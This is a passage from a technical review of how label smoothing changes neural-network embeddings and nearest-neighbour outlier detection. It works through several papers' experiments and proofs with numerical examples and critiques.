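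Embeddings with tighter classes were less useful for sorting images into other classes. Kornblith and colleagues trained linear classifiers on each fixed network's embeddings for eight new datasets. With smoothing, accuracy on car models fell from 60.3% to 54.8%. Accuracy on cat and dog breeds rose from 92.0% to 92.9%, but 25 of those 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. When they classified each image by its nearest neighbours, smoothing lowered accuracy on five datasets and raised it on three, mostly by one or two percentage points. Smoothed embeddings therefore retain much of the neighbourhood structure of classes the network has never seen.

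### Which layers change

A detector that combines distances from several layers, as Bahri and colleagues' does, gains from smoothing in the earlier layers only if smoothing changes those layers too. Kornblith and colleagues compared layers by means of *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). For each layer, they computed a matrix of the covariances between the embeddings of every pair of images. CKA is the cosine similarity of two such matrices from two networks:

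$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{vec}(C_1)\cdot \mathrm{vec}(C_2)}{\|C_1\|_F\,\|C_2\|_F}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in $C_1$ and $C_2$, and the denominator is the product of the two matrices' Frobenius norms. A value of 1 means that both layers arrange the images in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale.

They trained two networks with each loss from different random starting weights and compared them on ImageNet's validation images. Most layers were highly similar whichever loss was used. Consistent differences appeared only in the last third of the 50-layer network, from about the 13th block of layers onward. The pattern was the same in Inception-v3. The share of neurons with non-zero output was also broadly similar across losses in the first three stages of the 50-layer network and differed only near the end.

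This is evidence against a large change of shape in the early layers, but it does not rule out contraction there. CKA ignores overall scale, so halving all the distances in an early layer would not change the result. CKA could also miss a slight tightening of each class on ImageNet, because Kornblith and colleagues computed it on batches of 1,500 images from 1,000 classes, where only about one pair in a thousand consisted of two images from the same class.

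A theorem about training on wrong labels gives a reason to expect the scale to shrink in every layer. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (Cornacchia, Hazła and colleagues, 2021) studies *label noise*, which replaces a training example's label with a random one with probability p at each step. The average target is the smoothed target with α = p. The paper proves that when a two-class network's prediction disagrees with the label it receives, a small enough gradient step reduces the overall size of the weights in every layer.

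The proof relies on the fact that doubling the weights of any one layer in a ReLU network doubles the output, provided all constants are folded into the weights. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. When an output has the wrong sign, moving it closer to zero lowers the loss, so the gradient step shrinks each layer's weights. The same reasoning applies to label smoothing once the predicted probability exceeds the smoothed target, because an output closer to zero then lowers the loss. Examples below the target have the opposite effect, so the theorem doesn't determine the final size of the weights. Smaller weights also may not produce smaller embeddings in the 50-layer network, because it uses batch normalisation, which rescales activations between layers.

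Cornacchia and colleagues also found that label noise makes neurons fire less often. They trained a network with a single hidden layer of 240 neurons to compute a function of 60 binary inputs. Adding noise at p = 0.2 reduced the number of neurons that a typical input activated from about 94 to 47, in both the training and test sets, and reduced the test error from 49% to 21%. Label noise is similar to label smoothing but not equivalent, because random labels also make the training steps noisier. The network's only hidden layer is also its penultimate layer, so the finding is compatible with changes that occur only near the end of a deep network.

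Smoothing may therefore contract early-layer representations proportionally, but the evidence for tighter classes comes from late layers. A proportional contraction doesn't change the AUROC of a score computed from a single layer. It can change the AUROC of a score that sums distances from several layers, because a layer that shrinks more than the others contributes less to the sum.

### Training errors and the MaxSup remedy

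Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the clustering to the training examples that a network gets wrong. They split the term that smoothing adds to the hard-label loss into two sums:

$$\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{z_m < z_y}(z_y - z_m) \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{z_n > z_y}(z_y - z_n)$$

The first sum runs over the wrong classes whose logits are below the correct logit $z_y$, and it discourages large gaps between those logits and $z_y$. The second sum, which Zhou and colleagues call *error amplification*, runs over the wrong classes whose logits are above $z_y$, so it is zero for a correctly classified example. For a misclassified example it is negative, and it becomes more negative as a wrong logit rises further above $z_y$.

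The name overstates the effect at usual strengths. Suppose there are four classes and α = 0.1, with a correct logit of 2 and wrong logits of 5, 1 and 0. If the logit of 5 rises to 6, the second sum falls by 0.025, but the hard-label loss rises by about 0.955. The total loss still rises by about 0.93, so smoothing slightly weakens the correction but doesn't reward the mistake.

Their accuracy results also suggest a small effect. On ImageNet, a transformer network reached 74.21% with hard labels, 75.91% with smoothing and 75.98% with only the first sum. The last two differ by less than the standard deviation of 0.16 points they report across runs with smoothing. Adding only the second sum lowered accuracy to 73.63%, but that test omitted the first sum and weighted the second differently.

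Their remedy, *MaxSup*, penalises the gap between the largest logit and the average logit, whichever class the largest logit belongs to. For a correctly classified example this is the same as smoothing. For a misclassified example, it pushes down the wrong top logit and leaves the correct one alone. Zhou and colleagues trained 50-layer networks on ImageNet and measured the same distances by angle as Kornblith and colleagues. They also trained a linear classifier on the embeddings to sort CIFAR-10 images:

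| Training | Within-class distance | Within-class distance as a share of overall distance | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.311 | 0.597 | 81.4% |
| Smoothing | 0.263 | 0.531 | 74.6% |
| MaxSup | 0.293 | 0.481 | 81.0% |

MaxSup recovers more than half of the within-class distance lost to smoothing, which is the basis for claiming that it restores variation within classes. But the overall distance between images (second column) grows even more, so relative to that distance, classes are tighter under MaxSup than under smoothing. MaxSup still keeps nearly all of the hard-label network's accuracy on CIFAR-10. This does not fit the pattern Kornblith and colleagues found across their losses, in which greater relative separation went with poorer transfer.

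The comparison doesn't establish that training errors cause most of the clustering, because MaxSup removes the second sum and also pushes down the top logit when it is wrong. Training errors can't be the whole cause, because the second sum is zero for correctly classified images, and by the end of training Kornblith and colleagues' smoothed networks classified 93.6% of the ImageNet training images correctly.

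Zhou and colleagues also measured the distances among validation images, which are inliers not used in training. The within-class distance fell by 23%, from 0.331 with hard labels to 0.254 with smoothing, compared with a 15% drop among training images. The validation figures are about 2% too low because the formula counts each image's zero distance to itself and ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, but this barely affects the comparison between the two losses. Smoothing therefore also brings new images of a class closer to one another in angle, although a k-NN radius depends on their distance to the training images.

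## How nearest-neighbour distances shrink for inliers and outliers

Bahri and colleagues measured the distances between new images, both inliers and outliers, and their nearest training images. Their results support the hypothesis that smoothing makes embeddings contract and shrinks distances within a class by a larger factor than distances between classes. They call this the *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis*. For example, it holds if smoothing cuts the typical distance within a class from 2 to 1 and the typical distance between classes from 10 to 9.

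Most of the evidence on class geometry agrees with this. *Label Smoothing++* (2025) plots the training set of Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing photographs in ten classes, and the clusters are visibly more compact with smoothing. The plot uses t-SNE, which places high-dimensional points on a plane and is designed to keep neighbours together. Because t-SNE can distort the sizes of clusters and the gaps between them, the plot is weak evidence about distances. The paper also reports that smoothing makes the cosine distances between class centres equal.

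For classes to be equally spaced, the centres of similar classes must move apart relative to the others, as the two poodle classes did in Shen and colleagues' network. The hypothesis can therefore hold for typical distances but not for every pair of classes.

It may also depend on the loss. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies contrastive methods, which train the embeddings themselves by pulling each example towards its own class and spreading the examples apart. In one such loss, the pull term is the sum of an example's squared distances to all class centres, weighted by the smoothed target. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the example's own centre has a weight of 0.91 and every other centre has a weight of 0.01. The term that spreads examples apart doesn't depend on the labels. Bahavan and colleagues conclude that smoothing weakens the pull towards an example's own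 class.

That doesn't prove that smoothing loosens the clusters, because cross-entropy splits in the same way:

$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k = -\sum_k q_k z_k + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The target $q_k$ appears only in the first term, so smoothing weakens the pull towards the correct class here too, yet the clusters become tighter. But contrastive methods also rescale every embedding to length 1, which limits the gaps between classes even under hard labels. This leaves less for smoothing to correct, so its effect on the clusters could differ.

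### From classes to outliers

Bahri and colleagues present better k-NN detection as an implication of their hypothesis, but it also depends on a separate claim that inliers approach the training data faster than outliers do. The hypothesis covers only examples of the classes in the training data and does not specify where the network maps other inputs.

Suppose embeddings are one-dimensional. One class has training examples at −1 and 1, and another has them at 9 and 11. A new inlier of the first class lies at 1.4 and an outlier at 3, so their distances to the nearest training example are 0.4 and 2. Smoothing then moves the training examples to −0.5 and 0.5 for the first class and to 8.5 and 9.5 for the second, and it moves the inlier to 0.7. The distance within each class has halved, while the average distance between classes has dropped from 10 to 9, as the hypothesis requires. The inlier's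 distance has halved to 0.2. The outlier could end up anywhere:

| What happens to the outlier | New position | Distance to nearest training example | Change from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays where it was | 3 | 2.5 | × 1.25 |
| It moves halfway to the class centre | 1.5 | 1.0 | × 0.5 |
| It lands in the cluster | 0.6 | 0.1 | × 0.05 |

The training examples are in the same places in all three rows, so no measurement of class clusters can distinguish these cases. In the last row, the outlier is closer to the training data than the inlier is, so a distance score would rank them the wrong way round. This is *feature collapse*, where a network maps outliers onto the same embeddings as inliers. If an outlier has the features that the network uses to recognise a class, the network may move it closer to that class's examples as it moves those examples closer together.

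New inliers may not move inwards with the training examples either. If the first class had tightened to −0.1 and 0.1 but the new inlier had moved only to 1.0, its distance to the nearest training example would have risen from 0.4 to 0.9. When a cluster tightens, its training examples move away from its old edge, so an image left near that edge ends up farther from its nearest neighbour. The scattered validation examples in Müller and colleagues' projections suggest that this could happen in practice.

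Work on *open-set recognition*, in which a classifier must reject inputs from classes absent from its training data, often relies on the same inference that outliers will be far away if the known classes are compact. Bahavan and colleagues argue that compact, well-separated classes reserve the remaining space for unknown ones. Compact classes do leave more empty space, but the training loss doesn't include any unknown examples, so it doesn't directly push them into that space.

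### What the histograms show

Bahri and colleagues tested where outliers go by plotting histograms of the distance from each test image to its nearest training image, layer by layer, for networks trained at α = 0 and α = 0.1. They did this for two pairs of datasets:

| Network | Training data and inliers | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers | Fashion MNIST, photographs of clothing | KMNIST, handwritten Japanese characters |
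| LeNet5, a small convolutional network | SVHN, photographs of house numbers | CelebA, photographs of faces |

In both pairs, smoothing shortened the distances of inliers and outliers, but by a larger factor for inliers. The outliers therefore moved towards the training data, as in the middle row of the earlier example.

The nearest-neighbour distance is the right quantity to measure because it is the detector's score at each layer. But the evidence is limited. Both networks are small and have ten classes, and in both dataset pairs the outliers look nothing like the training images. Neither pair tests outliers that share many features with a training class, such as a new kind of shirt, which are more likely to land in a cluster.

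The result also has to be read off plots, which show the direction of the change more clearly than its size. The networks at α = 0 and α = 0.1 were trained separately, so some of the difference could come from randomness in training, such as the starting weights. The histograms show raw distances, which do not separate a change in the overall scale of the embeddings from a change in the relative positions of inliers and outliers.

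### Common scale and unequal contraction

Only the change in relative positions can affect detection at a single layer, because AUROC depends only on the order of the distances. An inlier at distance a and an outlier at distance b are in the right order when a < b. If smoothing multiplies the first by $c_{in}$ and the second by $c_{out}$, the condition becomes

$$\frac{c_{in}}{c_{out}}\,a < b$$

The two factors affect how inliers and outliers are ordered by distance only through their ratio, the inlier factor divided by the outlier factor. If an inlier's distance is 4 and an outlier's is 3, they are in the wrong order, but a ratio of 0.67 corrects this because 0.67 × 4 is about 2.7, which is less than 3. A ratio below 1 can correct wrongly ordered pairs but cannot reverse correct ones, and a ratio above 1 does the opposite.

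Equal contraction can look unequal on a plot, because larger distances shrink by more in absolute terms. If smoothing halves every distance, an outlier at 4 moves to 2 and an inlier at 2 moves to 1, so the outlier moves twice as far. Conversely, if inliers start closer to the training data and still move at least as far as the outliers, they must have contracted by a larger factor. Comparing the contraction of two histograms therefore requires measuring each shift relative to where that histogram started.

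Bahri and colleagues' detection scores give some evidence that inlier and outlier distances shrink differently, because the AUROC of individual layers mostly rises with smoothing, and shrinking every distance by the same factor would leave it unchanged. However, AUROC can rise even if the typical distance shrinks equally in both groups, because distances within a group don't all shrink by the same factor. Most wrongly ordered pairs involve the farthest inliers and the nearest outliers, so bringing in a few of the farthest inliers can improve detection even if the median distances of both groups halve.

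### A cleaner measurement

A better experiment would train several networks at α = 0 and several at α = 0.1, with everything else unchanged, and compute the k-NN radii of the same test images in each. If $m_{in}(\alpha)$ and $m_{out}(\alpha)$ are the median radii of inliers and outliers at a given layer, the contraction of each group is

$$C_{in} = \frac{m_{in}(0.1)}{m_{in}(0)}, \qquad C_{out} = \frac{m_{out}(0.1)}{m_{out}(0)}$$

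and the measure of unequal contraction is $R = C_{in}/C_{out}$. Rescaling all the embeddings of the smoothed network multiplies both contractions by the same number, so R doesn't change. A value below 1 means that inliers contracted more.

To find out whether either group moved relative to the rest of the embedding, the experiment also needs a measure of overall scale, S. One choice is the factor by which smoothing changes the average distance between training examples of different classes. Suppose that smoothing changes the distances as follows:

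| Quantity | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | Factor | Factor divided by S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between classes | 10 | 6 | 0.6 (S) | 1 |
| Median inlier radius | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Median outlier radius | 4 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

In this example, the outliers are closer to the training data only because the whole embedding has shrunk, while the inliers have contracted by a further third, so R is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. If the outlier radius had dropped to 1.6 instead, R would be 1. Both groups would then have tightened relative to the classes, and the change in typical distances would not help detection. Raw histograms would show shorter distances for both groups in either case.

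The choice of S affects the last column but not R. This choice matters because smoothing also rearranges the classes, so no single distance in the network measures scale alone.

Another way to remove scale is to rescale every embedding to length 1 before measuring distances. Sun and colleagues consider this step and a compact representation space key to making nearest-neighbour detection work. But rescaling each embedding separately also removes any difference in length between inliers and outliers. The resulting distances therefore reflect the contraction relevant to Sun and colleagues' detector, not to Bahri and colleagues' detector, which uses unscaled distances. R could differ between rescaled and unscaled distances.

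The ratio R would also differ slightly from 1 for two hard-label networks with different random starting weights, so computing it for such pairs shows how much variation to expect by chance. The experiment should also report the distances of the farthest 5% of inliers and the nearest 5% of outliers, since the medians don't show where the groups overlap. The outliers should vary in difficulty, from handwritten characters to clothing classes held out of training.

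### What later studies add

No later study appears to have repeated Bahri and colleagues' measurement while changing only the smoothing strength. The closest is *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), which compares 56 networks of the same 50-layer design, trained on ImageNet with different recipes. It reports that strong regularisation compresses the embeddings, leaves more of their entries at or near zero, and increases the overlap between inliers and outliers. If inliers contracted more than outliers, the overlap would decrease instead.

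Krumpl and colleagues' examples of strong regularisation are Mixup, CutMix and a recipe called TorchVision 2. The recipe reached the highest accuracy of the 56 networks, 80.9% against 76.2% for the original training method, but one of the lowest AUROC scores, an average of 74.3% over 21 detectors and eight sets of outliers. It includes label smoothing, but the low score can't be attributed to smoothing because the recipe also includes Mixup and CutMix, which they associate with the same overlap when used on their own. The result still shows that a training method can compress embeddings on a large dataset without keeping outliers at a distance.

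Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested more directly whether tight clusters help detect outliers. Ray trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, a penalty on the distance between each embedding and its class centre. The outliers were images of house numbers, images from 50 CIFAR-100 classes, and random noise. CenterLoss improved classification accuracy but lowered the average AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937. Ray attributes the drop to smaller margins between classes and a distorted covariance structure.

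The drop is small, and the detector uses more than distance. A small extra network combines the distance to the class centres, a cosine similarity and the uncertainty of the output probabilities. Ray trained this network partly on house numbers, one of the three kinds of outlier in the test. CenterLoss also tightens classes differently from smoothing. Ray's result is therefore a counterexample to the general rule that tighter classes improve detection, but it doesn't show what smoothing does to outliers.

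Bahavan and colleagues' method applies strong label smoothing to training examples that are already well separated from competing classes and weak smoothing to those that aren't. Compared with the original contrastive methods, which smooth all examples equally, it made the class clusters more compact and moved them further apart. It also generally improved the detection of unknown classes that closely resemble the known ones, by up to 4.7% in AUROC. Compactness may not be the only cause of this improvement, because the wider spacing between clusters and the accompanying rise in classification accuracy could each help separate known from unknown classes.

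## Why outliers might contract less than inliers, and when they would not

Bahri and colleagues support their histograms by proving (Proposition 1) that a certain kind of contraction raises the ratio of an outlier's k-NN radius to an inlier's. The proof assumes this contraction and does not show whether smoothing produces it. That depends on how training affects the representations of outliers, which are not in the training data.

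### Proposition 1

The proposition represents smoothing as a map φ that moves every embedding from its position under hard labels to a new one. The inliers fill a bounded region $\mathcal{X}$ that is convex, which means that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The map shrinks this region towards a point $x_0$ inside it, and moves each outlier towards Proj(x), the nearest point on the region's boundary:

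$$\phi(x) = \begin{cases} x_0 + \gamma_{in}\,(x - x_0) & \text{if } x \text{ is in } \mathcal{X} \\ \mathrm{Proj}(x) + \gamma_{out}\,(x - \mathrm{Proj}(x)) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A smaller γ means a stronger contraction, and the proposition assumes that $0 < \gamma_{in} < \gamma_{out} < 1$. If the training examples are numerous enough, and the outlier is far enough from the region, then with high probability

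$$\frac{r_k(\phi(x_{out}))}{r_k(\phi(x_{in}))} > \frac{r_k(x_{out})}{r_k(x_{in})}$$

where the left side gives the radii after the map and the right side gives them before it. This holds for every such pair of an inlier and an outlier, so the map can only improve the order of their distances.

For a one-dimensional example, suppose the inliers occupy the interval from −1 to 1, with a training example every 0.2. Let $x_0 = 0$, $\gamma_{in} = 0.5$ and $\gamma_{out} = 0.8$. With k = 1, a new inlier halfway between two training examples has a radius of 0.1, and an outlier at 2 has a radius of 1.

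| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | −1 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Outlier's position | 2 | 1.8 |
| Inlier's radius | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Outlier's radius | 1 | 1.3 |
| Ratio of the radii | 10 | 26 |

The printed map subtracts $x_0$ and Proj(x) at the end. These must be sign errors, so the map above adds them instead. With the printed signs, the outlier at 2 would land at 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, on a training example, and its radius would be 0.

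The proof compares how much each radius changes:

1. Let $r_u$ be the largest k-NN radius of any point in the region, and let d be the outlier's distance to the region. Before the map, the outlier's radius is at most $d + r_u$, because it can reach the boundary in d and k training examples lie within $r_u$ of there.
2. After the map, the outlier lies $\gamma_{out}\,d$ from the old boundary. The training examples have all stayed inside that boundary, so its radius is at least $\gamma_{out}\,d$.
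3. The map multiplies all distances between inliers by $\gamma_{in}$, so it multiplies an inlier's radius by exactly $\gamma_{in}$.
4. The ratio therefore rises if $\gamma_{out}\,d/(d + r_u)$ is greater than $\gamma_{in}$, or equivalently if

$$r_u < \frac{\gamma_{out} - \gamma_{in}}{\gamma_{in}}\, d$$

In the example, $r_u$ is 0.1 and the fraction is 0.6, so the proof covers outliers that lie more than 0.17 from the region. If $\gamma_{in}$ were 0.7 instead of 0.5, they would have to lie more than 0.7 away.

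The last step is to show that $r_u$ is small when there are enough training examples. The printed text has two more slips here, though neither damages the idea of the proof. A ball centred on an inlier must have at least a share $c_0$ of its volume inside the region, which rules out very thin spikes where training examples would be scarce. The condition is printed with "at most" instead, which every region satisfies with $c_0 = 1$. The upper limit on k omits the minimum density of the inliers, which affects how many training examples a ball contains.

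### What the map takes for granted

Proposition 1 shows that if the positions of inliers contract by a larger factor than those of outliers, the ratio of radii increases. It assumes this difference in contraction, so it can't explain why the difference would occur.

The map also contains a stronger assumption, which is that outliers approach the region's old boundary but never cross it. The training examples meanwhile withdraw from that boundary, which opens a gap. In the one-dimensional example, the gap alone is enough to raise the ratio, even if outliers contract as strongly as inliers or more strongly:

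| $\gamma_{out}$ (with $\gamma_{in}$ = 0.5) | Outlier's new position | Outlier's new radius | New ratio (was 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 14 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 10 |

The gap is most helpful for detecting the outliers that should be hardest to detect. An inlier at 1 moves to 0.5, but an outlier at 1.01 moves only to 1.008, so its distance from the training data grows from 0.01 to about 0.51. A real outlier that close to the inliers probably shares most of their features, so we would expect it to move with them.

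The growing distances also conflict with the histograms, in which outliers moved closer to the training data. With these two factors, every outlier within 2.5 of the region ends up farther from it. A change of scale, which the map doesn't include, could resolve the conflict. If smoothing also multiplied every distance by 0.6, the outlier's radius would fall from 1 to 0.78 and the inlier's from 0.1 to 0.03, and the ratio between them would still be 26.

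A single convex region is a poor model of a classifier's embeddings, which form a separate cluster for each class. The map shrinks the whole region towards one centre, so distances between classes shrink by the same factor as distances within a class. The Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis requires distances within a class to shrink by a larger factor, so the map doesn't satisfy the hypothesis named in the proposition's title.

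This flaw is easier to repair, by giving each class its own convex region and centre and moving each outlier towards the nearest region. The proof then still works if an inlier's k nearest neighbours all belong to its own class. The outlier started at least as far from every other class as from the nearest one, so after moving $(1-\gamma_{out})\,d$ it is still at least $\gamma_{out}\,d$ from every class. The repaired version still assumes that outliers stay out of the regions and that new inliers move exactly as the training examples do, although in real networks new inliers scatter more widely.

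### Guarantees for the k-NN radius, and how many neighbours they need

Bahri and colleagues also prove that the k-NN radius can detect outliers in any space, whether or not smoothing has shaped it. They assume that the density of inliers changes smoothly, so that the densities at two points x and x′ differ by at most $C_\beta \|x - x'\|^\beta$ for some β between 0 and 1. They define an outlier as a point where the density is zero. Their Theorem 1 sets the threshold

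$$r = \left(\frac{k}{2\,C_\beta\, n\, v_d}\right)^{1/(\beta + d)}$$

where n is the number of training examples, d is now the number of dimensions and $v_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. With high probability, every outlier has a radius above r. Some inliers do too, but only where inliers are rare, and a corollary limits how often this happens. Theorem 2 covers the order of the scores. If one point has a sufficiently higher density than another, it also has a smaller radius.

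All these results, including Proposition 1, require

$$k \ge 2^8 \cdot \log(2/\delta)^2 \cdot d \log n$$

where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Fashion MNIST has 60,000 training images. With δ = 0.05, the condition demands the following number of neighbours:

| Dimensions | Smallest k allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38,327 |
| 2 | 76,654 |
| 10, as in the logits | 383,270 |
| 256, as in the hidden layers of the Fashion MNIST network | 9.8 million |

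In two or more dimensions, the k that the theorems require exceeds the number of training images, so the radius doesn't exist. The experiments use k = 1, which the theorems don't cover. The detector may still work there, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

More data would lower the threshold only slowly. It shrinks in proportion to $(k/n)^{1/(\beta+d)}$, so with d = 256 dimensions and β = 1, halving it requires k/n to fall by a factor of $2^{257}$, or about $10^{77}$.

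The theorems also can't be combined with the proposition, because no distribution satisfies the assumptions of both Theorem 1 and Proposition 1. Theorem 1 requires a density that falls smoothly to zero at the edge of the inliers. Proposition 1 requires a density that stays above a fixed minimum everywhere in the region and therefore drops suddenly at the edge.

The theorems define outliers as points of zero density. In practice, the network may map an image from another source to a region where inliers are common. The theorems don't count such an image as an outlier, so they don't cover the case in which distance fails to distinguish it from inliers.

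### Why outliers might lag behind

Bahri and colleagues give no reason why outliers should contract less. One plausible reason is that the loss is computed only on training examples, so training moves an outlier's representation only to the extent that the outlier shares features with them. This is an inference, but the arithmetic of a single training step supports it.

Suppose that one layer computes h = Wa, where the vector a holds the activations of the layer before it. A gradient step on a training example with activations $a_i$ changes W by $-\eta\, g\, a_i^\top$, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h and η is the step size. For another input with activations a′, the step therefore changes the layer's output by

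$$\Delta h' = -\eta\,(a_i \cdot a')\, g$$

Every input moves along the same line, by an amount proportional to its overlap with the training example. If the training example has activations (1, 1, 1, 0), its overlap with itself is 3. An inlier with activations (1, 1, 0, 0) has an overlap of 2, so it moves two thirds as far as the training example. An outlier with (0, 0, 1, 1) moves one third as far, and an outlier with (0, 0, 0, 1) doesn't move.

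In full training, the activations change too, and millions of such steps add up. An outlier that moves less also may not contract less, because its radius depends on where the training examples go. The argument is therefore incomplete without establishing where outliers start.

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, collect evidence that outliers' representations start near the centre. They hypothesise that the maximum logit detects new classes well because it mostly detects the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. For example, a network trained on cars and trucks has detectors for wheels but doesn't need any for tails, so a dog activates few of its detectors.

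Vaze and colleagues trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and its embeddings were much shorter for images of the other four. Dietterich and Guyer, who cite this result, trained their own network on the same kind of split and counted the activations above 1. The average was about ten for images of known classes and about six for images of new classes. In a two-dimensional plot, training had pulled the known classes outward into six clusters, while the new classes mostly stayed in the middle. Such plots distort distances, so the shorter embeddings are better evidence than the plot.

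In another experiment, Dietterich and Guyer looked for the features responsible for low logits. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs and boats, and tested it on seven others, including cats and buses. To find the features that respond to an object, they blurred it in each photograph and recorded which activations changed. In the photograph with the lowest maximum logit, weaker activation of familiar features with positive weights lowered the logit by 6.2, while the three other types of feature together lowered it by only 1.3. Across all 857 photographs of new objects, the familiar features accounted for nearly all of the variation in the score.

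In the outlier photographs that the classifier scored as least novel, familiar features contributed more than they did in an average photograph of a known object. By the overlap argument, smoothing should move these outliers about as far as it moves inliers.

### Clusters that move inwards

If typical outliers do stay near the centre, the changes in class geometry would be enough to make outliers contract less than inliers. Let M be the distance from the centre to each class mean, and s the typical distance between neighbours within a class. An inlier has a radius of about s, and an outlier at the centre has a radius of about M if the clusters are tight. Smoothing shortens M because it limits the logits, and shortens s by a larger factor because the classes become tighter relative to their spacing.

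| Quantity | Hard labels | Smoothing | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to class means, M (outlier's radius) | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Distance between neighbours, s (inlier's radius) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

As in the histograms, both distances shrink, and the inlier's shrinks by the larger factor. The outlier in this example hasn't moved. Its radius is smaller because the clusters have moved towards it, whereas in Proposition 1 the outlier approaches and the clusters move away. This account is also an inference from separate findings, and it fails if outliers lie inside the clusters or if new inliers don't tighten along with the training examples.

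A finding about neural collapse, the late stage of training in which each class gathers at its mean, points the same way. Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, trained an 18-layer network and a transformer on CIFAR-10 and measured the angle between each class mean and the mean embedding of the outliers, which came from CIFAR-100 or SVHN. As training went on, these angles approached 90°. If an outlier of length ρ is at right angles to a class mean of length M, the distance between them is

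$$\sqrt{M^2 + \rho^2}$$

which is never less than M. With M = 10 and ρ = 5, for example, it is 11.2, whereas at an angle of 60° it would be 8.7. An outlier at right angles to every class mean therefore can't enter a tight cluster, however short its embedding is.

But the finding is about the average outlier, and Ben Ammar and colleagues point out that their theorem has the same limit. If some outliers lay on a class mean and others on the opposite side of the origin, their average could still be at right angles to that mean. Embeddings without negative entries can't cancel in this way, but a small minority of outliers could still lie in a cluster without changing the average much.

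Their detector measures what share of an embedding's length lies in the main directions of the training data. This share should be small for outliers at right angles to the classes. In the 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC was 0.959 for house numbers and 0.866 for CIFAR-100 images. When they trained the network on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the AUROC dropped to 0.703, below the 0.754 of the maximum softmax probability. Right angles are evidently less useful for detection when outliers resemble the training classes.

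Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, argue more directly that collapse helps detection. They found a correlation of 0.77 between the strength of collapse and the quality of detection across the layers of a 17-layer network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. They trained their networks with label smoothing of 0.1 because earlier work had found that it strengthens collapse.

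This is weaker support for unequal contraction than it seems. Later layers are more collapsed, but they also differ from earlier ones in other ways that could improve detection. The detector uses the energy score, a confidence score based on $\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, rather than a distance. The main experiments all use the same smoothing strength, so they can't show what smoothing contributes.

Their comparisons between networks also include several exceptions. Harun and colleagues added layers with fixed weights before the classifier to force collapse there, and measured NC1, which is lower when classes are tighter, and FPR95, the share of outliers accepted as inliers:

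| Network | NC1 | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 17-layer network, ordinary | 0.766 | 94.9% |
| The same with one fixed layer | 0.375 | 87.4% |
| The same with two fixed layers | 0.393 | 65.1% |
| The same with wider fixed layers | 0.320 | 69.7% |
| Small transformer, ordinary | 2.467 | 90.2% |
| Small transformer with two fixed layers | 2.748 | 83.2% |

All three versions with fixed layers had tighter classes than the ordinary 17-layer network and detected more outliers. But of those three, the one with the loosest classes was best at detecting outliers. In the transformer, detection improved even though the classes became looser. So tightness can't be the only cause of the improvement. Another could be where a network puts its outliers.

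### Feature collapse and distance-preserving networks

A network can also map outliers onto a class. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two classes of points in a plane and a grid of unrelated points around them. An ordinary network squeezed the whole plane almost onto a line, and one grid point that had been far from both classes landed in the middle of one of them.

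An outlier can contract as much as an inlier because a classifier needs only the differences that separate its classes. Suppose two classes lie around (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The first coordinate is enough to tell them apart, so the network can discard the second. If it does, a point at (−1, 50) gets the same embedding as the centre of the first class, however tightly label smoothing draws that class together.

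van Amersfoort and colleagues prove that a particular training objective encourages this. They study deep kernel learning, which puts a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, on top of a network's embeddings. Its objective includes a penalty that falls as the embeddings of the training examples become more alike. Smoothed cross-entropy contains no such penalty, so the proof doesn't carry over to it. Discarding unneeded differences is possible under either objective.

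Their remedy is to make the network roughly preserve distances between inputs. For any two inputs x and x′, its embeddings should satisfy

$$L_1\,\|x - x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x) - h(x')\| \;\le\; L_2\,\|x - x'\|$$

The lower limit prevents feature collapse, because distinct inputs can no longer share an embedding. The upper limit prevents small changes to an input from causing large jumps in the embedding. *Residual connections*, which add a layer's input to its output, approximate both limits when combined with *spectral normalisation*, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances. If a layer multiplies distances by at most c, where c is below 1, then the block formed by adding the layer's input to its output multiplies them by at least 1 − c. The guarantee weakens with depth, since ten blocks with c = 0.5 could still shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size.

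They tested two versions of deep kernel learning on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as outliers:

| Method | AUROC, unconstrained | AUROC, distance-preserving |
|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | 0.498 | 0.959 |
| GPDNN | 0.876 | 0.958 |

Without the constraint, the first method did no better than chance, although it classified 93.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. But the unconstrained networks also had a different architecture, with 19 layers and no residual connections, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference.

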